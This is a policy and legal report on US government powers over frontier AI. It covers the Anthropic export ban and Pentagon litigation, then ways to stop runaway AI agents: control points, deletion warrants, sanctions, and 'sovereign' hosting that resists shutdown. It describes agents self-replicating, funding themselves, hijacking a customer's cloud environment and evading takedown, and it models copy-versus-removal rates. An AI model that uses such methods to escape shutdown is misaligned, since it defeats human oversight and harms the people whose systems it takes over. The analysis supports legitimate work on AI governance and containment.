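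Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law requires such approval for an AI model, but for 18 days the export ban had worked as a licensing system for two products.

### The GPT-5.6 delay and Executive Order 14,409

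While those controls were still in force, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest and staggered the release. The model went on general release in July. No directive required OpenAI to comply. The government's leverage came from a voluntary agreement on model testing that OpenAI had signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined similar arrangements by May 2026.

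OpenAI could therefore have refused without breaking the law, whereas wilfully violating export controls is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's products off the market in an evening, and it may have agreed partly because it expected a directive if it refused.

Both measures concerned who could use a model. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but neither measure limited what a developer's staff who still had access could do with a model internally. The agents in the July attack, some of them powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, ran on OpenAI's own computers.

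Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed in early June, did not supply the authority for either measure, although it seems the natural source. The order recognises risks from frontier models and agents but does not name anyone who may halt a deployment. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, meaning compulsory government approval, for the development of new models. The order mostly provides for voluntary cooperation. It sets up the framework for early access and a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. Its firmest instruction is for prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking and fraud.

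Under the preclearance clause, this section of the order gives officials no power to require preclearance, but they can still use other laws. An executive order can't repeal an export-control statute. The administration could therefore disclaim preclearance at the start of June and still decide, at the end of the month, when Fable 5 could return to the market. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited the episode in arguing for the AI Kill Switch Act, saying that Commerce had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law.

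### The Pentagon dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody at the Pentagon treated these limits as a security risk at the time.

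During talks about a new military platform in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth, the department's secretary, required a clause of this kind in all its AI contracts. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that vendors should not dictate operations.

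Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a ban on unlawful uses would not be enough. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

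#### The ultimatum and the designation

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

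These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the other that it was essential. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He chose to exclude Anthropic rather than use the Defense Production Act.

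#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon issued its formal designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute during what it called "an active military conflict", and upheld it 2-1 on September 25.

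| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What is a supply-chain risk? | The risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that any person will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
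| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes, because the government had shown no urgency | No, a later hearing was enough because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
| Were milder measures available? | The Pentagon did not properly consider them | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
| Does the designation stand? | No | Yes |

Lin found little support for the government's security case. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum rested on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had deployed them, which the government later dropped. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they had lost trust in Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon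 had also kept negotiating for a contract after calling the company a danger.

The D.C. Circuit focused on how Anthropic trains Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" its design, so the Pentagon could fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing functions the military needed. The law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the same reasoning could cover any supplier able to push a software update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

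Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, which concern sabotage and malice. Her reading is the more natural one, because if the phrase covered every change a supplier makes to its own product, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage.

The rulings conflict less on speech than they seem to. Katsas found that Anthropic's refusal to sign the new terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude. But the wider ban that Lin considered also required a contractor that made aircraft parts to stop using Claude in its payroll department, which the refusal does not explain. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*, the government conceded that this requirement had no statutory basis.

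#### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. ETV Bharat notes that the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's judgment set aside the broader bans but left the government free to choose its own suppliers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision as of November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. But the full court rehears very few cases, so those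 three are weak evidence that it will rehear this one.

### Further steps toward state control

The Pentagon tried to change a contract, and the Commerce Department restricted who could use a product. A government that wanted to control a system directly would need stronger powers. The United States already has some of these powers but would need new laws for others.

| Step | What the government gains | Legal authority | Main obstacle |
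| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compelled priority | First claim on a company's products and services | Defense Production Act, Title I | May not override the supplier's terms or require a retrained model |
| Requisition | Possession of a facility or its output | Military Selective Service Act, section 18, if the owner refuses a military order | Congress wrote it for factories and physical goods |
| Part-ownership | Votes, information or a veto over some decisions | An agreement with the owner | The owner can refuse |
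| Nationalisation | Ownership and control of the company | A new act of Congress | Compensation, and staff who may leave |

#### Compelled priority

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so the power could lapse.

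If Hegseth had carried out his threat, the case might have depended on what he ordered. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject an order if the customer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since every version of its military policy had contained them. The government could have replied that a supplier's terms cover matters such as price and payment, and can't defeat the purpose of a defence order.

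The government would find it harder to demand more than the existing product. Lin found that the limits in the military usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Deleting them would therefore require no engineering. But Claude also declines some tasks because of its training, and removing those refusals would mean making a different model. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is unsettled whether the government can also order a product that the company has never made and doesn't want to make.

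The Act would be of limited use against a runaway system because it lets the government compel companies to supply things but gives it no general power to shut them down. A government under attack could use it to obtain computing power or the services of security engineers. The government can also use it to require information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he ordered developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

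#### Requisition and part-ownership

The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, but Congress has repealed that part. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles the armed forces need. Nobody has tested whether a hosted AI model counts as an "article" or a data centre as a "plant". A seized data centre might also belong to a cloud provider that had not refused any order.

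Part-ownership avoids these questions if the owner agrees. In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants that Congress had funded. The size of a stake matters less than the rights attached to it. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government got a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. In China, a state investor holds 1 percent of one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries but has a seat on its board.

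The US government was able to get the golden share because the sale needed its approval. Leading AI developers can raise money privately, so they have less reason to accept a government shareholder. But since June 2026 they have known that officials can take a model off the market, which gives the government leverage. Even a board-level veto would be too slow for an emergency that develops in hours, unless it came with staff inside the company who could act on it.

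#### Nationalisation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6-3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. Existing laws might have let him take over some plants, but he had not used them. A president who cited only an emergency to seize an AI developer would face the same objection.

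Congress could authorise a seizure, as it did in 1916. The government used that statute to take over the railways in December 1917, during the First World War, paid the owners rent based on their earlier profits, and returned the lines in 1920. Renting might suit an AI emergency better than buying, given the price. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion, which is close to a year of American military spending. The government could not force researchers to stay under either arrangement.

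### Constitutional limits

Even when a statute authorises its actions, the government has to respect the Bill of Rights. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them, but the Anthropic rulings show that such a claim depends heavily on proving why the officials acted. Lin had evidence of motive in angry public posts and a memorandum that mentioned the press. A company would have much less evidence if an official gave only technical reasons or, like Commerce in June, gave none.

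An order to retrain a model would raise the separate question of compelled speech. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech, but the FBI found another way into the phone before a higher court could decide. Anthropic could make a similar argument about training, but its chances are uncertain because the judge in the Florida chatbot case was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a model's output as speech.

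The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of a protected interest. In an emergency, courts may accept a hearing afterwards. Lin thought a hearing would have been useful in the Pentagon's case, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models. By contrast, officials trying to stop an agent that was breaking into new networks every hour would have a strong reason to act before holding a hearing, but less reason to delay it for months once the agent was shut down.

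The same amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so whether the government stops a system or takes it over can change what it owes the owner by billions of dollars. In 1943, the government seized a coal mine belonging to the Pewee Coal Company to avert a strike. The Supreme Court later held that the government owed the company for operating losses, even though the seizure was temporary. During the same war, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would do more useful work elsewhere. In 1958, the Court held that the government owed the gold mines' owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

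The government might therefore owe no compensation for a stop order, although courts sometimes treat very severe regulation as a taking. Copying a model's weights would be more like seizing the coal mine. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property, and weights that a developer keeps confidential would probably count as trade secrets. The developer would still have its own copy, but much of the weights' value comes from nobody else having them.

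### Whether state control concentrates too much power

Compensating the owner doesn't address another objection to government control of advanced AI, which is that it could help someone seize or abuse power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone trying to do so has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. If AI systems can do these people's work and reliably obey whoever controls them, human refusal is no longer much of an obstacle. Amodei made a related argument in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and asked for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, including in democracies.

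On this view, a developer that can refuse the government is one of the remaining checks, and nationalisation would remove that check. Nationalisation would probably also leave fewer organisations able to build the most powerful systems, making it easier for one faction to control them all. The danger exists even if current officials mean well, because their successors would inherit the systems.

It is odd, however, to rely on a private owner to protect public liberty, because nobody elected Anthropic's board and a company could misuse a powerful system too. One developer's refusal also had little effect on what the military could do, because others were willing to supply it. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and in 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

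The national-security reply is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, so a supplier that forbids lawful uses is replacing their judgment with its own. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system, the military cannot be sure the system will work when it is needed.

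Some evidence suggests that trained-in restrictions can get in a government's way. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody accused the company of bad faith, but a commander would have less time to sort out such a problem. The appeal to lawful use is less convincing for surveillance, because the executive often decides in secret what the law allows, and courts may not learn of its decisions for years.

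Thayer's argument justifies the government buying from another supplier, as Anthropic itself suggested, but not banning contractors from unrelated business with the company. The hard case would arise if one developer's system were far ahead of the rest, or were the only thing that could counter an attack by a runaway system. The government would then have no other supplier. There would be a much stronger case for compelling the owner, but also much more reason to worry about what officials might do with the system afterwards.

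In 1918, Congress gave the government 21 months after the peace treaty to return the railways it had taken over. A similar deadline for AI would be harder to enforce, because an agency could return a model's weights and keep a copy.

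## Cutting a system off from computers, networks and money

Stop orders, requisition and nationalisation all depend on an owner who can still reach the system. If the owner has disappeared, refuses to cooperate or has lost control, a government can turn to the companies whose services the system uses. A cloud provider can switch off a server, and a payment firm can freeze an account, without knowing who owns the system.

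An owner who has lost control of a system can still help investigators. A developer, for example, can tell them what its model's traffic looks like and cancel the keys it issued. If the owner has vanished, investigators have only what the hosts and victims recorded.

### The control points

The table shows who holds each control point and how American law applies to it. In an emergency, many companies would probably act before receiving an order, because their terms of service let them suspend customers for abuse.

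| Control point | Who holds it | Legal orders that reach it | What else an order could disrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres and cloud accounts | Cloud providers and data-centre owners | Search and seizure warrants; court orders to assist | Other customers on the same machines |
| Chips | Chip makers before sale, buyers afterwards | Export controls before sale; seizure warrants afterwards | All other work on those chips |
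| Network access | Internet providers, carriers and domain registries | Domain seizure warrants; court orders to block traffic | Unrelated sites that share an address |
| Credentials | Model providers, sign-in services and other issuers | Court orders; export controls on access to a model | Legitimate software that uses the same key |
| Payment services | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and token issuers | Seizure warrants, forfeiture and sanctions | People the agent owes money |

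#### Data centres and cloud accounts

Cloud customers usually rent virtual servers, which are shares of a physical machine that behave like separate computers. A provider can switch off one virtual server and leave the others running, but if police seize the physical machine, every customer on it goes offline.

In March 2026, American investigators used seizure warrants against virtual servers and internet domains, according to Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide* (2026). The servers controlled four botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that criminals operate remotely. Investigators could use a similar warrant against an AI agent's rented server if the agent was using it to commit crimes. The warrant would be of little use against a hosting company with no business in the United States, because American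 officials would need help from police in the host's country.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that a system running only in data centres would be relatively straightforward to shut down. They are much less confident about one that has spread to personal computers, and say that finding every copy could be effectively impossible. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to dangerous AI development.

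#### Chips

Export controls can keep chips from a buyer, but they don't stop chips already sold from working. To act on those chips, a government has to know where they are. Barnett and his co-authors think governments could start tracking shipments and inspecting data centres without any new technology. They give their lowest readiness grade to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use. That grade means that not even working prototypes existed. Nvidia has since built optional software that estimates where a chip is, but a customer who wants to hide a chip's location can decline to install it.

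A remote off switch in every chip would be more powerful, but it would give hackers a single target and foreign buyers good reason to look for chips without one. For now, chip records are more useful for finding an agent than for stopping it, because they show which buildings could be running a large model.

#### Network access

A carrier can discard all traffic to a given address, and a court can let police take over a domain name. Both methods work well against software that has to contact a fixed address for instructions, but less well against an agent that can make its own decisions and move to a new server.

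Blocking an address can also make unrelated websites unreachable. In 2022, Austrian internet providers obeying a copyright order blocked addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and cut off thousands of sites that had nothing to do with the case. Shutting down the whole internet would be far more drastic, and officials would need separate plans for it.

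#### Credentials

For most agents, a model provider holds the weights. The agent sends the provider requests along with a secret key that identifies the account, and the provider can cancel the key. This is the most precise control point, since cancelling one key affects only the software that uses it. If the agent stole the key, the victim's programs will also fail until the victim gets a new one.

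A model provider can cancel a runaway agent's access keys only after working out which customer is the agent. Cancelling keys does not stop an agent that runs its own copy of openly published weights. Governments therefore have much more power over agents that rent a closed model than over agents that can download an open one.

#### Payment services

Banks and card companies check their customers' identities, so an agent without an owner would probably rely on cryptocurrency. No company can freeze bitcoin in a wallet whose secret key only the agent holds. But the main companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze tokens at a given address. The GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers licensed under it to be able to obey lawful orders to freeze tokens. Exchanges that convert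 cryptocurrency into ordinary money can also block withdrawals.

American civil forfeiture law is well suited to taking money from an AI agent that has no owner. The government sues the property itself, as in *United States v. $124,700*, so it doesn't have to find or convict an owner. If nobody claims the property, the government usually wins by default. But it must connect the money to a crime, so it couldn't take an agent's money merely because the agent had no owner. To collect bitcoin, it would also need the key or the help of someone who had it.

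### Two conditions for continued operation

To fund itself, an agent must earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues express this as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue and C is its operating cost, both over the same period, such as a week. Operating cost includes running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

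Independent AI systems may earn little more than they spend. Qu and colleagues report that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. At that price, the blog-writing agent that reportedly made $200 in a week would have had $32 left for servers, tools and fees, and losing one platform could have left it unable to cover its costs.

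A government can make an agent run out of money by getting platforms to close its accounts or by driving it to more expensive hosts. But savings could keep an agent running for a long time. With $10,000, it could spend $24 a day for more than a year without any income. An agent that steals computing power may need very little income.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball objects to cutting off every agent that has no owner. He thinks agents shut out of lawful work would turn to crime, just as drug bans left the drug trade to criminals. He would freeze the assets of criminal agents and let law-abiding ones trade. His argument depends on excluded agents being able to earn enough from crime to cover their costs. If they couldn't, a ban would reduce the number of agents, and some might never turn criminal.

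#### The race between copying and removal

Qu and colleagues argue that a lineage of copies persists if new copies appear faster than existing ones are taken down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where λ is a rate).

Suppose there are 20 copies of a system, each producing an average of 0.10 new copies a day, while hosts and police remove 15 percent of the copies a day. On the first day, about two copies appear and three disappear. The expected number after *t* days is 20 × e^((0.10 − 0.15)*t*), which halves about every 14 days and falls below one after about 60 days. If they remove only 7.5 percent a day, the expected number doubles about every 28 days.

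| Day | Expected copies, removal at 0.15 a day | Expected copies, removal at 0.075 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 10 | 28 |
| 28 | 5 | 40 |
| 60 | Just under 1 | 90 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 190 |

Some copies may still be running when the expected number falls below one. If copies multiply and disappear independently at these rates, there is about a 29 percent chance that at least one is still running on day 60. The authorities would have to continue for about 97 days to be 95 percent sure of having removed them all. If they stopped early, any remaining copies could multiply again.

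Acting early also helps. At the slower removal rate, a lineage with one copy still has a 75 percent chance of dying out eventually, because the authorities may remove that copy before it multiplies. With 20 copies at the start, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent.

#### What the model leaves out

In the model, the authorities remove a fixed share of the copies however many there are, but investigators have limited time. Suppose they can remove at most three copies a day. They can shrink a lineage of 20 copies, which produces two new ones a day, but a lineage of more than 30 produces over three a day and will keep growing.

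The model also treats each copy as a separate target. If all 20 copies rent the same closed AI model, its provider could stop them together by cancelling their access. Freezing a shared wallet could also stop them all. These shared dependencies may matter more to a government than the average speed at which running copies are taken off their hosts.

Other omitted factors favour the agent. Hosts will find the most visible copies first, so removal may slow as the number falls. The agent may change its methods, or leave an inactive copy of its files that nobody notices. The two conditions also interact, because new copies cost money and an agent that barely covers its costs has nothing left to pay for them.

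### Deleting software from other people's computers

Governments already have a way to remove harmful software that no owner will stop. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small programs that let them return and control a server remotely. The FBI asked a court in Houston for permission to remove the web shells, and the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) made the request public. The FBI said most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the files themselves, because they lacked the skill or the files were hard to find.

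The court let the FBI enter the servers for 14 days and wait up to 30 days before notifying their owners. Agents used the web shells' passwords to copy each shell as evidence and then order the server to delete it. The FBI had tested the command on one of its own servers and briefed an outside expert. The warrant allowed no other changes, so agents couldn't repair the flaws the hackers had used to get in.

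Later operations crossed borders. French police and Sekoia, a French security company, found that they could command PlugX, a Chinese-backed malware program, to delete itself. The Justice Department says the FBI used nine warrants from August 2024 to January 2025 to delete it from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The French-led side of the campaign covered 10 countries under a separate legal framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

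In the latest case, the Justice Department announced on November 12, 2026, that it had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized domains that controlled it (*Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026). Criminals used the malware to sell access to victims' computers, and it had infected at least 25,000 of them since 2018.

#### Whether the warrants would work on an agent

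The rule behind the 2021 warrant, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, lets one judge authorise remote searches in many places. It applies when officials are investigating certain computer-damage crimes and the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts. The FBI argued that installing a web shell on a computer counted as damage. Installing a copy of an agent on a hijacked computer would probably count as damage for the same reason.

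The rule probably would not cover a copy on a server that the agent had rented and paid for, because nobody had damaged that server. Officials would need an ordinary warrant or the host's cooperation. The rule also requires an investigation of a crime, and the main offence requires a person who intended the damage. Officials could reasonably suspect at first that somebody was behind the agent, but their legal basis would weaken if they concluded that nobody was.

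The practical difficulty may be greater. The FBI had passwords for the web shells, and PlugX accepted a command to delete itself. An agent might have no such weakness, and if deleted, it could return through the same flaw it first used to get in. The PlugX warrants covered roughly five months. In that time, the growing lineage in the example would go from 20 copies to about 850.

The March 2026 botnet operation shows how governments and companies can use several control points together. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) lists 15 private firms that helped the investigation, including Amazon's cloud business, the sign-in company Okta and PayPal. The network carrier Lumen also blocked traffic. The authorities targeted the servers that sent commands to the devices, so they didn't need to clean three million devices first. Copies of an AI agent that each made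 their own decisions would have no such server to target, unless they all depended on one company's model.

Deletion warrants also let the government enter the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. Before the rule took effect in 2016, the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, argued that remote searches raised serious constitutional questions and that Congress should decide on them. Removing an agent could be more intrusive than removing a web shell, because the agent might have scattered its files among the victim's own. Testing the command first, notifying the owner and forbidding other changes would reduce the risk, but the agent would keep copying itself during the testing.

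### Sanctions on software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. It runs through smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, as the Yale Journal on Regulation notes.

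The sanctions barred Americans from any dealings with Tornado Cash and listed wallet addresses and its website, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They lost in the trial court but won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on November 26, 2024.

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the ability to change some of its contracts. The Fifth Circuit concluded that these contracts weren't property because nobody could control them or keep others from using them, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains. According to Sidley's *Global Arbitration,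 Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), the ruling is binding only in the Fifth Circuit and left in place the sanctions on contracts that someone could still change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

#### What the ruling means for an ownerless agent

An agent couldn't escape the law merely by having no owner. A large language model is far too big to run inside a smart contract, so the agent needs servers, whose owner can exclude others from them. The ruling would matter if the agent used an unchangeable smart contract to store its money or coordinate its copies. It might also matter for openly published weights, which nobody can easily keep others from using, but no court has decided this.

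Sanctions law would have another gap even without *Van Loon*. If nobody owns the agent, the government may be unable to name a foreign country or person with an interest in the agent's property. Congress could close the gap by letting the Treasury block dealings with software directly, but it would have to define that software narrowly enough to exclude ordinary open-source programs.

Even while in force, the sanctions never switched off the Tornado Cash contracts. They worked by scaring people away from dealing with them. For part of late 2022, more than half of new Ethereum blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions, came through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions. Other participants still included them, so a user might only have to wait longer.

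The same pressure would probably hurt an agent more. Tornado Cash's contracts sit on a network that keeps running for other reasons, and users pay a fee each time they use the contracts. An agent needs someone to sell it computing power every day. If most hosts refused, it might still find a willing one, but probably at a higher price.

### Hosting that no one party can override

Some agents already run on infrastructure designed to resist interference. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that such infrastructure can prevent any single party from shutting down an agent. They call the degree of resistance "infrastructural hardness" and measure it by who could intervene, regardless of how intelligent the agent is.

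An agent is especially hard to cut off when it runs on a network of machines belonging to many independent operators. The network uses a blockchain program to match jobs to machines and pay the operators in tokens. The agent keeps its keys in a sealed trusted execution environment, where the operator, the chip maker and even the agent's developer cannot reach them.

Hu and Rong's clearest example is Spore.fun, the project in which agents with wallets reproduce. They say that even its developers can't terminate an agent once it is running. Truth Terminal, by contrast, depended on an X account that the company could have suspended. Many agents may depend on a company in this way, since even an agent that nobody can switch off needs customers, and it will often find them through an ordinary company.

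Hu and Rong's claim is convincing if it means that no single order will stop every copy. It is less convincing when they call stopping such an agent an "architectural impossibility", because each operator can still unplug its own machine. The authorities would again have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them, with more hosts to reach. Hu and Rong also write that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer of its infrastructure, and that several parties acting together might stop it when one could not.

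They overstate the protection at some layers. They write that a blockchain participant who refused particular transactions would break the network's rules, but many refused Tornado Cash transactions and kept operating. A chip maker can stop vouching for a processor's security, although this could affect every customer who relies on that processor. Researchers with physical access to machines with such processors have also extracted secrets from supposedly sealed environments.

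#### The limits set by computing cost

The largest openly published models have hundreds of billions of weights or more and need several data-centre chips with fast connections between them. Few volunteers own such equipment, so an agent that uses the best models can run in fewer places, and a government has fewer operators to contact.

An agent can't easily get the computing power it needs by hijacking ordinary devices. Many of the three million devices in the March botnets were television boxes, cameras and routers, which could flood a website with traffic but couldn't run a large model at a useful speed. An agent could switch to a smaller model that runs on a home computer, but it would probably do worse work and earn less.

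Because of the cost of computing, a capable agent therefore needs conspicuous hardware, which makes it easier to find than a weaker one. Small models keep improving and computing keeps getting cheaper, so an agent that needs a data centre today may need much less hardware in a few years. Hu and Rong suggest using economic dependencies in another way, by designing markets for tokens and computing so that harmful agents struggle to get paid.

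### Identity checks for cloud customers

A government could require hosts to identify their customers before an agent does damage. Barnett and his co-authors suggest strong identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms. Checks at cloud providers would make it harder for an agent to copy itself, and those at work platforms would reduce its income.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. Anthropic faced the same problem when it received an export directive in June 2026.

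#### The cost to privacy

Cloud servers host businesses, newspapers, political groups and support services for abuse victims. A rule that linked every server to a passport would create databases that hackers could steal and officials could misuse. Dissidents would be most at risk from an order to disclose who runs a site.

Ball proposes limiting the checks to large-scale computing, where he would forbid anonymous accounts, while still allowing anonymous social-media accounts. This seems reasonable, since an agent running a large model needs far more computing power than a blog does. Most big customers already pay by card or bank transfer, so the rule would take little anonymity away from them.

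The threshold would be hard to set. An agent could stay below a high one by using a smaller model or spreading its work over several accounts. If the threshold were low enough to cover one copy of a capable agent, it would also cover students and small research groups. For services below the threshold, Ball suggests checking that a customer is human without identifying the person. Such a check could slow an agent down, but investigators still wouldn't know whom to contact.

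#### What the checks would miss

An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. In July, OpenAI's agents took over an environment that a legitimate customer had rented from Modal. A check on that customer would have found nothing wrong, though it would have given Modal someone to warn. Agents could also get past a check with a stolen identity or the name of someone willing to lend it.

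Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated systems acquire computing power. This could catch a hijacked account that suddenly starts dozens of servers. But ordinary business software also adds servers automatically when demand rises, so providers would need a quick way to ask the customer before cutting anything off. This monitoring requires less personal information about customers but more information about what they do.

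National rules would push some agents toward hosts in countries without such rules. The United States could respond by blocking sales of advanced chips to those hosts. These export controls could help limit future copies, though they can't stop a chip already in service. Hosts that have older chips or suppliers outside American control would have less reason to comply.

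## Who decides in an emergency, and what exercises have shown

A government facing a runaway AI agent would have to make several decisions in quick succession, some before it knew whose agent it was. This table shows who would make them in the United States as of December 2026.

| Decision | Who would make it | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has something gone wrong? | The developer, or a victim's security staff | A federal duty on developers to tell the government |
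| Whose system is it? | The FBI, with the intelligence agencies | Quick access to records that developers and hosts hold |
| What should the government do? | The president and his security advisers | A law that lets an official order a running system off |
| Who coordinates companies and agencies? | CISA, if the event is a cyber incident | A clear leader for other events |
| What evidence must survive? | The developer and its hosts, until investigators ask | A general duty to keep records before anyone asks |
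| When may the system run again? | Usually the developer | An agreed test, or an official who must approve |

### From the first alarm to the restart

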